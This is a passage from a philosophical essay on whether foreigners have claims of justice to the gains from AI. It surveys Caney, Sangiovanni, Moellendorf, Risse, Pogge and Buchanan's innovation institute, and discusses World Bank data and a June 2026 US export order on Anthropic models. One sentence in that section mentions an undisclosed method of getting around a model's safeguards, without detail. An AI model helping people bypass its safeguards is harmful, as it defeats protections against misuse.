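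Caney answers a similar objection from Moellendorf, who found it implausible that we could owe justice to intelligent beings on a planet orbiting a distant star. Caney says this example is misleading because the beings may not be human and helping them might be impossible or extremely expensive. He replaces the planet with an island across a dangerous channel. People on the rich mainland can see through telescopes that the islanders are badly off. The mainlanders have never traded with them, damaged their environment or prevented them from crossing, but could end their poverty at a reasonable cost. Caney thinks justice requires the mainlanders to do so.

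The island case shows that people can have serious duties to strangers with whom they share nothing, but not that these are duties of equality, because the islanders are poor and Nagel's humanitarian duty would also require the mainlanders to help. The two-societies case has the same limitation. Atlantis is a harder test because nobody there or elsewhere lacks what they need, and Caney's view is least persuasive in this case.

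Julian Culp criticizes Caney's method more generally in *Critical Remarks on Simon Caney's Humanity-Centered Approach to Global Justice* (2016). Caney says he uses reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. Culp argues that someone using this method cannot cleanly separate justifying a principle from applying it, so Caney cannot consistently treat social practices as irrelevant to justifying a principle. Caney could perhaps concede that judgments about real practices are evidence for or against a principle, but still deny that people must share a practice before the principle covers them.

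Tan avoids the problem by accepting that we would not owe equality to newly discovered aliens who were thriving but worse off than we were, though we might still have to rescue them from disaster. He thinks we would owe them equality if common rules stopped them from using the Earth's resources or redirecting the sun's energy, and that the actual world resembles this second case.

Tan's exemption for Atlantis might therefore fail once outsiders have to respect the island's borders and property, because they could say that common rules are turning its good luck into their disadvantage. A rule against trespassing seems a weak basis for a duty of equality. Tan can answer that the rules must affect people's lives pervasively and profoundly, which a border around a few diamonds may not do. But that answer brings back a threshold like the one that troubled Beitz.

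Someone might also object that whether common rules affect you is itself a matter of luck. Tan replies that luck egalitarianism explains what justice requires once questions of justice arise, not when they arise. Tan's reply is consistent, but it is unlikely to satisfy Caney, because the person in his poor society would be just as unlucky if the rules did not apply there.

### Relational equality

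The Atlantis objection draws on a different idea of why equality matters. Relational egalitarians such as the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson hold that equality is about how people relate to one another, and that large gaps in wealth are unjust when they let some people dominate others or treat them as inferiors. If two societies have never met, neither can dominate the other, so a difference in their wealth does no such harm.

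Anderson also argues that luck egalitarianism has absurd results. In Tan's summary, she and other critics say that it would abandon people who ruined themselves through bad choices, pay for plastic surgery for ugly people, and treat the unlucky with contempt by implying that their lives are worth less. Tan answers that his principle covers only the distribution of what people have beyond their basic needs. Humanitarian duties protect people from destitution even if they caused it themselves. Ugliness becomes a matter of justice only if institutions turn it into a social disadvantage. Correcting such institutions is not contemptuous, because it gives people what they were entitled to from the start.

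These replies work well for Tan, but Caney can't rely on all of them, since he does not limit justice to the effects of institutions. He can instead deny that equality has only one purpose. He notes that inequality within a country may damage trust and health in ways that inequality between countries does not. One can accept these reasons for domestic equality and still think that unequal opportunities are unfair everywhere. Anderson's account explains why domination is wrong, but it would rule out the Atlantis claim only if domination were the only thing that could make inequality unjust.

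Relational egalitarians can also object to some international inequalities. If a country's AI let it dictate terms to its neighbours, those neighbours would have a complaint about its power over them, even if they had enough to live on. Limiting that power might address the complaint better than giving them a share of the profits.

### A country that invents alone

Suppose two countries have no dealings with each other, and equally talented and motivated children in both have a 40 percent chance of finishing university. One country then invents an AI tutor using only its own people and resources, and its children's chance rises to 80 percent. Children in the other country are no worse off than before. On Nagel's and Blake's views, they have no claim to equal treatment, and on Beitz's 1979 argument they have no claim based on cooperation. On Caney's view they do have a claim, because children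 who differ only in where they live no longer have equal opportunities.

Tan sides with the institutional views if no rules connect the countries. But if the inventing country belongs to an international order that enforces borders and patents, as every country in effect does today, he thinks foreigners can object when those rules turn their place of birth into a serious disadvantage. His disagreement with Caney therefore matters much less for actual AI companies than for Atlantis.

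On Caney's view, contact can still matter. In one of Caney's examples, poor people in a remote part of Indonesia become entitled to medicine when better trade links make it possible to supply it at a reasonable cost. The same reasoning suggests that the foreign children's claim to the tutor would grow stronger as it became cheaper to provide. Caney also accepts that people have a negative duty not to take part in an unjust global order, and that negative duties are usually weightier than positive ones. A country that cut its ties with the world might therefore have a less weighty duty, but the foreigners would still have a claim.

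The inventors need not give up every reward. Tan allows inequalities that result from choice and effort, and Caney's argument about being Swedish leaves room for rewarding hard work. But most citizens of the inventing country did not build the tutor, and their citizenship alone would not entitle them to better opportunities than equally able and motivated foreigners. Caney allows that a state may have a special duty to protect its own citizens' entitlements, so it could take the lead in providing the tutor at home. It would also have a general duty to protect the entitlements of people abroad, which would be no smaller than those of its citizens.

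## Middle views on which foreigners have weaker claims of justice

Several philosophers take a position between Caney's and Nagel's. They think that citizens owe one another more than they owe outsiders, but that people who share rules, markets or a planet also have duties of justice to one another. Cohen and Sabel's duty of inclusion is one such duty. These philosophers disagree about where foreigners' claims come from, which affects who could claim a share of the gains from AI and how large that share would be.

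### Sangiovanni on sustaining goods together

In "Global Justice, Reciprocity, and the State" (2007), the political philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni bases equality among citizens on what they do for one another. On his account, everyone needs certain goods, such as protection from attack and a stable system of property, to make and carry out a plan of life. A state can provide these goods only because its residents pay taxes and obey the law. Those who prosper under the system therefore owe everyone who helps sustain it a fair return, which he takes to be an egalitarian share.

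People don't have to do much to count as contributors. Heaney (2016), in *Revising Sangiovanni's reciprocity-based internationalism*, explains this with Sangiovanni's example of a night-watchman state, which runs courts, police and an army but no public schools or hospitals. Even there, rich residents can keep their wealth only because poorer ones respect the law and pay taxes, so the rich don't give a fair return if they support nothing beyond that minimal state. Sangiovanni makes a similar argument about disabled citizens, who help sustain the same system but often can't get into the places where public life goes on.

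On Heaney's reading, contributing more doesn't entitle a citizen to more, so someone who contributes 10 units has no larger claim than someone who contributes 9. This keeps the view from favouring the most productive people, but it makes "fair return" a slightly odd description. If a citizen's share doesn't depend on how much they contribute, the argument seems to rely partly on a prior idea of citizens' equal standing.

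Sangiovanni doesn't think the global order is reciprocal in this way. It lacks "the financial, legal, administrative, or sociological means" to guarantee such goods on its own and depends on states to provide them. He thinks duties weaken as institutions loosen, so members of the European Union owe one another something, though less than fellow citizens do.

### Which goods do countries sustain together?

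According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sangiovanni limits foreigners' distributive claims to the public goods that the international system produces. Suppose a country has an income of 100, of which 5 depends on communications standards that many countries maintain together. The other countries could claim a fair share of the 5 but not of the remaining 95. Beitz's fallback position is similar in structure but covers gains from international cooperation in general, including trade.

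Kaul, Conceição and colleagues, in *Why Do Global Public Goods Matter Today?*, argue that globalization expands private trade and also makes life more public, because events in one place affect people everywhere and governments adopt more common rules. Disease surveillance, internet standards and patent treaties are plausible examples of goods that countries sustain together. Sangiovanni's argument for equality, however, concerns goods that people need for any plan of life, which may include disease surveillance but not the many technical standards that are merely convenient.

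Heaney accepts Sangiovanni's principle but thinks it already applies abroad, to international ownership of capital and to some trade between states. If an American company owns a data centre in Kenya, its shareholders rely on Kenyans to respect its property, just as rich residents rely on poor ones in the night-watchman example. Sangiovanni could reply that the Kenyan state sustains the property system and can tax the company in return. That is a good answer unless the company can avoid the tax by moving its profits elsewhere. Heaney acknowledges that the relations he identifies are fairly narrow, so they would not give every foreigner a claim to a share of everything.

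*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice* (Sahebi and Formosa, 2024) points out that low- and middle-income countries supply minerals, labour and data for AI but may miss many of the benefits. Selling ore to a chip manufacturer isn't the same as sustaining a collective good. A miner's most direct complaint may be about low pay or dangerous work, and she can make it without claiming a share of AI profits.

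Sahebi and Formosa's point about regulation fits Sangiovanni's theory better. They argue that the European Union, the United States and, to a lesser extent, China in effect write the rules for AI that other countries have to follow. If these rules create a stable world market, countries that comply with them help sustain it. But a very poor country with hardly any AI industry contributes little, so its claim would be weakest even if its people need the technology most. Beitz's 1979 argument had the same problem with isolated countries.

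### Moellendorf's conditions and the charge of hidden coercion

Moellendorf, who defended equal opportunity across borders, offers a more general test. He thinks people who owe one another equal respect also have duties of social justice to one another if they belong to an association that meets four conditions:

1. It is relatively strong.
2. It is largely nonvoluntary.
3. It provides a significant part of the background rules for their public lives.
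4. People can control the norms that govern it.

A chess federation fails the second condition because its members can easily leave. The world economy seems to meet all four. A country can hardly withdraw from it, its rules affect what people can buy, sell and own, and governments can change those rules. The conditions are jointly sufficient, so a duty could still exist where one of them isn't met.

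According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moellendorf thinks that states also meet all four conditions but that different principles apply to them. Members of a state owe one another "inclusive and equal citizenship", whereas participants in the world economy owe one another reciprocity, which is less demanding. Since both associations meet the four conditions, the conditions can't explain this difference, and Moellendorf needs a further argument about what makes citizenship special.

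The encyclopedia also suggests that these views may implicitly rely on coercion. If an association is nonvoluntary because leaving it would ruin a country, membership looks coerced. If Sangiovanni's collective goods are necessary for a decent life, a threat to withhold them looks coercive too. The middle views would then differ from Blake's mainly in counting more things as coercion.

Sangiovanni uses a thought experiment to separate cooperation from coercion. A terrorist attack disables a just state's police and army for several years, but most people go on obeying the law out of solidarity. A group of rich citizens then argues that, since nobody can force them to pay, they no longer owe the high taxes that keep incomes fairly equal. Sangiovanni thinks they are plainly wrong. Everyone still helps to sustain the same institutions, so other citizens' claims on the rich haven't changed.

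Blake replied that the case is unrealistic and that a subtler threat remains, because people who break the law might lose its protection. Sangiovanni (2016), in *Is Coercion a Ground of Distributive Justice?*, removes that threat by imagining that everyone knows people who stop paying taxes will keep all their rights and suffer no penalty. The rich still seem to have a duty to pay. Neighbours might complain about them, but social pressure to do what justice requires isn't the kind of coercion that violates autonomy. To claim that it is, Blake would have to assume that the rich no longer owe the taxes, which is the point in dispute.

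Sangiovanni also questions whether coercion is a clear enough idea to support Blake's theory. Country A might agree to keep selling its AI models to country B only if B lets A use its military bases. On Blake's account, A coerces B only if the proposal would leave B worse off than it morally ought to be, so the proposal is coercive only if A already owes B the trade. But by the same standard, a state that fairly punishes murderers doesn't coerce them, because they have no right to escape punishment. Blake's definition lets him avoid treating every hard bargain between countries as coercion, but it casts doubt on his claim that ordinary criminal law is coercive.

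I think Sangiovanni wins this part of the argument, because his example is good evidence that equality among citizens doesn't depend on the police. It doesn't show that looser cooperation between countries creates similar claims, since the people in his example already share a full set of institutions. Moellendorf can answer the charge more simply by saying that an association can be nonvoluntary without being coercive. For example, people don't choose their first language, but they usually learn it without being threatened.

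Other philosophers accept that coercion matters but deny that only states exercise the relevant kind. *A Brief for Pluralism* argues that coercion can create duties of justice even if other things can too. Valentini (2009) describes an impasse between cosmopolitans and statists, and she later argues that different forms of international coercion call for different principles.

The encyclopedia raises a second worry that is harder to answer. If the WTO wrongly forces poor countries to adopt a bad development policy, we can explain why it should stop without a principle of equal shares. This is convincing when an institution can simply leave people alone, but some rules have to divide benefits. A patent treaty, for example, must set a length of protection, and any length will favour some countries over others. Choosing a fair length requires a distributive principle, though not necessarily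 an egalitarian one.

### Risse's five grounds of justice

Mathias Risse, a philosopher at Harvard, thinks the mistake is to look for a single source of claims. Risse (2011), in *Global Justice*, distinguishes two middle positions. On the first, which he calls graded internationalism, weaker versions of the principles for states apply to looser associations such as the WTO. On the second, pluralist internationalism, there are several grounds of justice, each with its own principle. Risse defends the second in his book *On Global Justice* (2012), which Christian Barry, in *Review of Mathias Risse, On Global Justice*, discusses. The five grounds are roughly as follows:

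| Ground | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Membership in a state | Principles like Rawls's for dividing income, wealth and opportunity among members |
| Common humanity | Protection of what people need for a distinctively human life |
| Common ownership of the earth | An equal opportunity to meet basic needs, so far as this depends on the earth's original resources |
| Membership in the global order | Human rights that states and international organizations must help secure |
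| Subjection to the trading system | A fair distribution of the benefits of trade |

Risse bases the special demands of the state on both coercion and cooperation. A state has direct access to people's bodies and property, and its members jointly produce the goods they need. Christian Barry objects, as Abizadeh did to Blake, that these features may be enough to justify demands of equality without being necessary for them. Risse also argues that egalitarian principles are so demanding that they need an especially close relationship to justify them. Barry replies that unequal institutions are also demanding for the people who end up with fewer opportunities.

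Foreigners' claims are weaker on this view in that they don't include equal shares. But Barry stresses that for Risse they are just as stringent as other claims of justice, so other concerns can't easily override them. A foreigner who asks only for clean water may therefore have a claim as hard to set aside as a citizen's claim to a larger income. This matters for the earlier worry that poorer citizens could absorb an entire windfall. A list of grounds doesn't settle which claim comes first, but it does mean that the citizens' claim doesn't take priority just because it is a claim of justice.

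Common ownership makes only limited demands. Risse imagines that the population of the United States shrinks to two people, who use surveillance to keep everyone else out. In the 2011 paper he says that the two should surely admit immigrants, because they are using so little of the land. Barry reports that in the later book Risse considers their conduct unreasonable but not unjust if the people outside can meet their basic needs elsewhere. Barry thinks readers who find this implausible should consider a more generous account of common ownership. The principle also covers only resources that exist without human effort. It applies to the minerals in a chip but not to the model that runs on it, and a claim based on shared knowledge would need another argument.

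### An institute for innovations that spread too slowly

"Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation" (2011), by the philosopher Allen Buchanan, the legal scholar Tony Cole and the political scientist Robert Keohane, applies a middle view directly to technology. It leaves open which theory of justice is right. It begins with extreme deprivation, which most theories condemn when people neither chose nor deserved it, and adds two wrongs that can occur even when everyone has enough to live on.

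One wrong is exclusion. Suppose drugs or implants let most people think and communicate so well that they develop a new and very productive way of working together. People without the drugs or implants couldn't take part, much as a person in a wheelchair can't enter a courthouse that has no ramp. The AI tutor in the earlier example could have a similar effect if employers everywhere came to expect the skills it teaches. The other wrong is domination, where a technology gives some people unacceptable political power over others. Neo-republican philosophers think that one party can dominate another without ever interfering. On their view, a country that could shut down its neighbour's hospital software at will has too much power even if it never does so.

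Buchanan and colleagues consider banning dangerous innovations, but they think the effects are too hard to predict and that banned research would move to other countries. They focus instead on useful inventions that spread slowly because patents let their owners charge monopoly prices or refuse to sell. They propose a Global Institute for Justice in Innovation, which countries would create by treaty. It could give prizes and grants, but its main power would be to authorize compulsory licences, which let other firms make a product without the patent owner's consent. The process would have five stages:

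1. The institute puts a product on a watchlist and tells its owner privately.
2. If access doesn't improve, it issues a public warning.
3. If the owner still does too little, the head of the institute proposes a licence for a particular country and invites comments for perhaps 45 or 60 days.
4. An assembly votes on the proposal.
5. The owner gets a last chance to improve access. The country may then issue the licence, for between one and ten years.

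Suppose a diagnostic device costs $4 to make and sells for $40. The institute would license enough firms to bring the price close to $4, charging them little or nothing. It would compensate the patent owner from its own funds, because a royalty on each sale would push the price up again. Buchanan and colleagues expect owners would usually lower their prices to avoid a licence, so the institute would rarely have to issue one.

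One objection is that this would discourage invention. Buchanan and colleagues agree that it would if owners got no compensation, especially for products meant for poor people, which are the most likely targets. But they think paying the full monopoly price would cost too much and reward the behaviour they want to prevent. They propose a "fair price" in between, above the usual royalty of 2 to 5 percent, and possibly research subsidies. Owners would also keep their patents in richer markets, where they earn most of their money. These answers are reasonable for a drug that sells mainly in rich countries, but weaker for a malaria drug, since its owner may have no other market.

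Another objection is that powerful firms or governments could capture the institute. The assembly might have 32 members, with eight each from industrialized countries, developing countries, charities and other non-governmental organizations, and patent-holding firms. A licence would need a supermajority overall and a majority in three of the four groups. The aim is to prevent any one group from having a veto, but two groups could still block a proposal together. If four industrialized countries and four firms refused to support it, it would fail even with the other 24 votes, because neither group would have a majority. The rule could become less strict after a delay of about a year.

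Firms and rich governments might also threaten, for example, to withdraw aid or other products from a country that planned to use a licence. The treaty would forbid such threats, allow appeals to a tribunal, and impose steeper penalties for repeat offences. This might protect small countries better than the existing rules on compulsory licences, under which each government has to act alone.

Buchanan and colleagues compare their institute with Pogge's "Patent 2", under which a company could give up its ordinary patent rights in return for payments based on how much its drug reduces disease worldwide. They doubt that companies would trust governments to keep paying. In 2007, only five small European countries exceeded the aid target of 0.7 percent of national product that the United Nations General Assembly had set for rich countries in 1970. They also worry that whoever measured a drug's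 benefits would have a reason to understate them to pay less. But their own institute would have the same incentive, because it would both set the fair price and pay it. It would need less money than Pogge's fund if owners usually gave in, but owners would have less reason to give in if they doubted that the institute could afford to compensate them.

The institute's licensing power would work better on patented products, such as medicines developed with AI, than on AI models themselves. A company can keep a model on its own servers, so a rival with a licence might have nothing to copy. Buchanan and colleagues allow for extra payments to owners who hold secret information that a licensee needs, but the institute could not use these payments to compel owners to cooperate. A licence also wouldn't help much where clinics lack electricity or computers, and the institute would act only if there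 were evidence that a licence would remove the obstacle.

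## Why countries are rich or poor, and how far they depend on each other

A licence to make a diagnostic device is of little use to a clinic without electricity. Rawls would explain the lack of electricity mainly by the country's own political culture and institutions. Pogge would also look at the international rules that let its rulers sell oil and borrow money. Their disagreement is partly about facts, as is the disagreement over whether countries are connected closely enough to owe one another more than emergency help.

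Some positions hardly depend on these facts. Nagel would deny that people in different countries can claim equal shares until they have a common government, however closely their countries were connected. Caney would say they have equal claims even if their countries had no contact. The facts matter most to Rawls and Pogge, and to philosophers such as Cohen, Sabel and Moellendorf, whose principles depend on the institutions countries share.

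### Institutions and the people who set them up

Many economists agree with Rawls that institutions matter a great deal. *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), by Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, studies former European colonies. Where settlers could survive the local diseases, they tended to build institutions that protected property and restrained rulers. Where many settlers died, colonial governments more often set up institutions for extracting wealth. The paper uses settlers' past death rates to predict how secure property is today, on the reasoning that those deaths could affect present incomes only through institutions. It concludes that institutions explain a large part of the income gaps among former colonies. The economist David Albouy later objected that the paper had given 36 of its 64 countries death rates recorded elsewhere, which makes the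 estimate much less certain.

If the finding is right, it supports only half of Rawls's argument, because he also holds that a people is responsible for its own prosperity, as in his example of the industrial and leisurely countries. The Congolese, for example, did not choose Belgian rule. The more a country's poverty results from institutions that came from foreign conquest, the less it reflects the country's own decisions.

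Colonial institutions can outlast independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that new rulers often inherit institutions that enrich whoever controls them, and so have little reason to reform them. Former colonial powers have sometimes encouraged this through corruption or military intervention. Local rulers share the blame, which makes it harder to say what the former colonizer owes, but it doesn't follow that their citizens are responsible too.

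Rawls's view would be stronger if countries with similar colonial histories now differ in wealth because their citizens chose different policies, and weaker if foreign rule still explains much of the gap between countries that now have decent governments. The cause of poverty matters most for countries that are well-ordered but still relatively poor, since Rawls thinks they have no further claim. It matters less for the poorest countries, because his duty of assistance applies whatever caused a society's burdens.

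Colonial history may also support claims to repair, such as debt relief or more open borders. These claims would be a poor basis for sharing an AI windfall, because they are against particular countries. Congo's would be mainly against Belgium, while most of the leading AI companies are in the United States and China. Colonial history also doesn't fully match present poverty, since Nepal is poor but was never a colony, and Singapore is a former colony that is now rich. Some philosophers avoid these problems by treating today's world economy as a continuation of colonial relations. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that their view then differs much from the view that shared institutions create claims of justice.

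### Selling oil and borrowing in a country's name

In his later work, Pogge goes further and argues that rich countries not only fail to help the poor but also violate their right not to be harmed, by imposing rules that predictably keep them poor.

Suppose a general seizes power in a country with oil. International law lets whoever effectively controls a territory sell its resources, so foreign buyers become the lawful owners of the oil and the general keeps the money. He can also borrow in the country's name, and a later elected government must repay the loans. Pogge calls these powers the resource privilege and the borrowing privilege. They make coups more profitable and help the general pay the soldiers who keep him in office. This could be one reason resource-rich developing countries have tended to grow slowly.

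Norway sells oil under the same rules and has no dictator, which shows that local institutions matter. The rules may still do harm, just as a drought causes losses even though farmers with wells lose less than farmers without them.

It may even be impossible to say which cause matters more. Suppose the general's country has an income of 4 units per head, which would rise to 8 if its courts could hold him to account or if foreign buyers refused to pay him. Either change alone would close the whole gap, so neither local institutions nor global rules can be called the main cause. Rawls could then be right that better institutions would make the country prosperous, and Pogge that better global rules would.

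Joshua Cohen objects that Pogge considers only two possibilities, that poor countries are responsible for their own poverty or that rich countries are. Development economists also point to geography, natural resources and political culture, and they disagree about how much each matters. Cohen's objection is a good one, but it also counts against Rawls, because a cause can lie within a country without being anyone's responsibility. A landlocked country, for example, did not choose its location.

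*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) lists the rules of the global economic and legal system among several causes of global inequality. This claim is more cautious than Pogge's thesis and easier to defend, but it supports a weaker conclusion. If the rules are one cause among many, rich countries may have to change them without having to make up for all the poverty in the world.

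Evidence about particular reforms would help test Pogge's case. The case would be stronger if coups became rarer, or ordinary people's incomes rose, after major buyers stopped dealing with unelected rulers, and weaker if those rulers found other buyers.

### What counts as harm

Even if everyone agreed about the causes, they could still disagree about whether the rules harm anyone, because whether a rule makes people worse off depends on the situation it is compared with.

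Suppose people in a poor country have an average income of 5 units under present global rules. That average would be 2 if their country had never dealt with rich countries, 8 under fairer rules that governments could realistically adopt, and 12 in a perfectly just world.

Risse thinks the usual way to find out what an interaction caused is to ask what would have happened without it. He points out that most people throughout history have been extremely poor. By this standard, the global order has raised incomes in the poor country by 3 units. He adds that the rich have gained far more than the poor, and that a theory of justice might condemn this gap even if nobody caused the poverty.

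The Canadian philosopher Alan Patten thinks Pogge is really comparing the world as it is with a just one. Everyone in the example has 7 units less than they would have in a just world. But Patten denies that rich countries cause this shortfall merely by failing to make the world just. If they did, every failure to help would count as harm, and Pogge's distinction between harming and not helping would disappear.

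Pogge replies that his baseline is a reasonable alternative set of rules that would leave fewer people without their basic rights. In the example, that baseline is 8 units, so the present rules leave people 3 units worse off. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland have since described six ways the global order might harm the poor despite these objections.

Risse's baseline seems too lenient when one party writes the rules for another. In the earlier example, a legal code left a cleaner far better off than she would have been without any law, yet she could still object that the state had rejected a code that was better for her. Poor countries can make a similar complaint about rules they had little part in writing. But this is a complaint about unfairness. To call it harm, Pogge still has to show that the alternative rules would work, which requires evidence about reforms.

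Part of Pogge's complaint doesn't depend on a baseline of this kind. The political philosopher Leif Wenar argues that a country's resources belong to its people, so a ruler who sells them without the people's consent is stealing. On this view, anyone who buys them is handling stolen goods, whether or not a boycott would make the citizens richer. Wenar wants Western countries to change their own laws so that they stop taking part in such sales.

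This applies to AI by a short inference, since chips contain minerals such as cobalt and tantalum. If an unaccountable ruler sold the cobalt, his citizens would have a claim for its value against the buyers, and perhaps against an AI company further along the supply chain. The claim would belong to those citizens rather than to the world's poorest people.

The *World Bank's World Development Report 2026* (2026) notes that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import AI surveillance technology after political unrest at home. The borrowing privilege could let such a government buy the technology with a foreign loan that the people it spies on may end up repaying.

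### What has happened since an earlier forecast

In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warned that AI could reverse what developing countries had gained by joining the world economy. They expected AI to reduce demand for the labour and natural resources that many of those countries sell, and to let a few winners in rich countries take most of the market.

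So far, AI has threatened fewer jobs in poor countries than in rich ones. The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate about 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income countries, where more people do office work. Its press release *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) reports that AI could make 16.2 percent of jobs in developing countries substantially more productive, close to the 18.7 percent in rich ones.

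There are signs that AI has reduced demand for some kinds of work. In China and India, employers advertised fewer jobs after generative AI arrived, especially entry-level jobs that were white-collar or required a lot of education. The World Bank also cites a large freelance platform whose clients sent 39 percent fewer jobs to developing countries in 2025, with most of the decline in work that AI can easily do. But some studies suggest that AI could increase outsourcing by making workers more productive, and others find no measurable effect. Estimates of how exposed countries are to AI could also soon be out of date. A country may look safe only because most of its people farm or run small shops, and it would no longer look safe if robots became good at manual work.

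Natural resources and manufacturing exports also remain important despite AI. Developing countries, led by China and Mexico, supply about half of the world's exports of products used to build AI systems.

Korinek and Stiglitz were more accurate about who would gain most. The World Bank expects the productivity gains from AI to be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in developing ones. In its most optimistic scenario for the 2020s, AI raises potential growth from 1.2 to 3.6 percent a year in advanced economies, but only from 4.1 to 4.9 percent in developing ones. Developing economies would still grow faster, but their lead in growth would shrink from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3. If these rates lasted, a developing economy that started at a quarter the size of an advanced one would reach half its size in about 25 years without AI. With AI, both economies would be richer, but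 reaching that point would take about 56 years.

Whether this is bad depends on the theory. Under the sufficiency principle, faster growth in poor countries is good, and the slower catching up does not matter in itself. Under a global difference principle, the growth is also good, but another arrangement would be better if it did more for the worst-off. Caney would object if equally talented and motivated people ended up with more unequal opportunities. The World Bank does not draw these philosophical inferences from the growth scenario.

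Wider use of AI in advanced economies accounts for about two-thirds of the difference in productivity gains. By April 2025, nearly 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 0.7 percent in low-income countries. The World Bank attributes such gaps partly to what countries already have, including electricity, skills and working institutions. It also observes that the countries that gained most from earlier technologies of this kind had built the foundations and moved quickly, and had not always invented the technologies themselves.

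This explanation is compatible with Rawls's view, since it gives domestic institutions a large role. His supporters could add that, by June 2026, Rwanda was the only one of 25 low-income countries to have published a national AI strategy. But it doesn't follow that people in the other 24 are responsible for missing out, and that claim is doubtful. In sub-Saharan Africa, 89 percent of ten-year-olds cannot read and understand a simple text, and they had no say in how their schools were designed. The evidence more strongly supports Rawls's advice to help by building institutions and skills as well as sending money.

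### Chips, minerals and the cost of leaving

AI also connects countries in ways that national income figures don't show. American companies design most of the advanced chips, and a company in Taiwan manufactures them using machines that only ASML, a Dutch firm, can make. South Korean firms supply memory chips. China has a strong position in rare earths. It has announced export controls on the minerals and the technology to process them, but has suspended several of the latest measures until November 2026.

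So even the United States does not develop AI alone. This supports the factual premise of Beitz's 1979 argument, that international economic relations produce large benefits and burdens. But the strongest links are between rich and middle-income countries. A very poor country that supplies no minerals and buys little AI is only weakly connected to this system, though other trade and financial rules may still bind it.

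Dependence is also very unequal. The World Bank projected that five American companies would invest about $775 billion in 2026, more than Argentina's annual output. Many developing countries have important minerals, but without the capacity to process them they rarely gain much bargaining power. Countries with local data centres still depend on foreign chips.

A country that sells most of its exports to the United States, or relies on it for defence, may choose American AI to avoid trouble, even if no one has threatened it. The World Bank sees a similar pattern in the Pax Silica Declaration, an American initiative on AI supply chains. Its 14 other signatories tend to rely on the United States for defence and trade more than the United States relies on them. They may also have joined for the investment, so the pattern does not prove that they felt pressure.

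A better test would be how hard it is for a country to leave. Between 2018 and 2024, companies released more than half of over 250 foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build applications, under some form of open licence. A country that can easily switch to one of these resembles Nagel's independent state, which makes bargains it can refuse. But the share of leading new models that are open has fallen since 2020, and running one at scale requires chips or rented computing power. If switching would disrupt a country's hospitals for years, Moellendorf's condition that membership be largely nonvoluntary fits much better. Cohen and Sabel could then say of AI what they said of the WTO, that opting out is not a real option. They would still need to identify a body that makes the rules, since depending on a supplier is not the same as living under shared institutions.

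Countries can also affect one another without a shared institution. India has announced that foreign cloud companies and data-centre operators will pay no tax on their business there until 2047. The World Bank warns that countries competing for AI investment could outbid one another until companies keep much of the profit and taxpayers bear much of the risk. Each government is free to set its own taxes, but if it raises them alone, companies may build their data centres elsewhere.

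Cases like this fit an argument by the political theorist Miriam Ronzoni. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks we should ask whether a global basic structure ought to exist, given how states use their power over one another, instead of whether it already does. On this approach, proof of a damaging tax race would be a reason to protect each country's ability to tax, and so would support common rules on taxing AI companies. A claim to equal shares would need a separate argument.

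### The export-control order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer, including Americans, to comply. Its other models remained available.

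Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald (2026). Anthropic understood that the government was concerned about a method of getting around Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that other public models could already do what the method revealed. S&P Global (2026) reported that other government agencies did not review the order, and that a senior Commerce official said no such review was required.

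In late June, the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5. It then lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks, as DW reported. Fable 5 was available worldwide again by 1 July (Fortune, 2026).

A government can give foreigners' interests full weight and still restrict a dangerous model, because misuse could harm foreigners too. But equal moral consideration would require officials to count what ordinary users abroad stood to lose, and to ask whether a narrower restriction would have worked.

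A hospital in Nairobi that used Fable 5 to read scans would have lost the model overnight because of a decision by officials whom Kenyans cannot vote out. On the neo-republican view, superior power need not be domination if law, due process and democratic control constrain it. American courts and voters can partly constrain the Commerce Department, but they have little reason to do so for Kenyans. The hospital could therefore object to the power itself, even though the government restored access in less than three weeks.

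This inference rests on one short episode. The order was addressed to a company and did not tell Kenyans how to live, so Blake could deny that it coerced them in the way a state coerces its citizens. The hospital might also have switched to another model the next day. A long cut-off that left the hospital without a good substitute would be much stronger evidence of domination.

Even then, the hospital's complaint would support a demand for notice, an explanation and reliable access, or for help running its own model. It would not by itself support a claim to Anthropic's profits, because the hospital would still have lost Fable 5 if Kenya had owned a tenth of the company.

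## Whether advanced technology is a common inheritance

The arguments so far for giving Kenyans a share of the gains from AI start from something that connects people, such as trade, common rules or shared humanity. Another argument starts from the technology itself. An AI model draws on centuries of mathematics, science and writing from many parts of the world. If that knowledge is a common inheritance, what companies build with it might belong partly to everyone.

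In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (July 2026), Gabriel and Kasirzadeh make five arguments, one of which is that advanced technology is a common inheritance. They begin with two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births. The family kept them secret, and other doctors had nothing similar until the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn presented his own version in 1723. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented the modern three-point seat belt, and the company let other carmakers use the design for free. The belt has since saved perhaps 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

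### What the Central Claim promises

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's Central Claim about advanced technologies is that "everyone has a claim to benefit materially from their invention and use". A technology counts as advanced if it changes many parts of life and could do enormous good, depending on how people distribute and use it. Electricity qualifies, and they expect AI to qualify too.

The benefit has to be real, so a farmer who may legally buy an AI service but can't afford it has not benefited. The benefit can reach her directly, through a public service that uses the technology, or as money. The claim does not include a say in how companies or governments run the technology, because that would need a separate argument.

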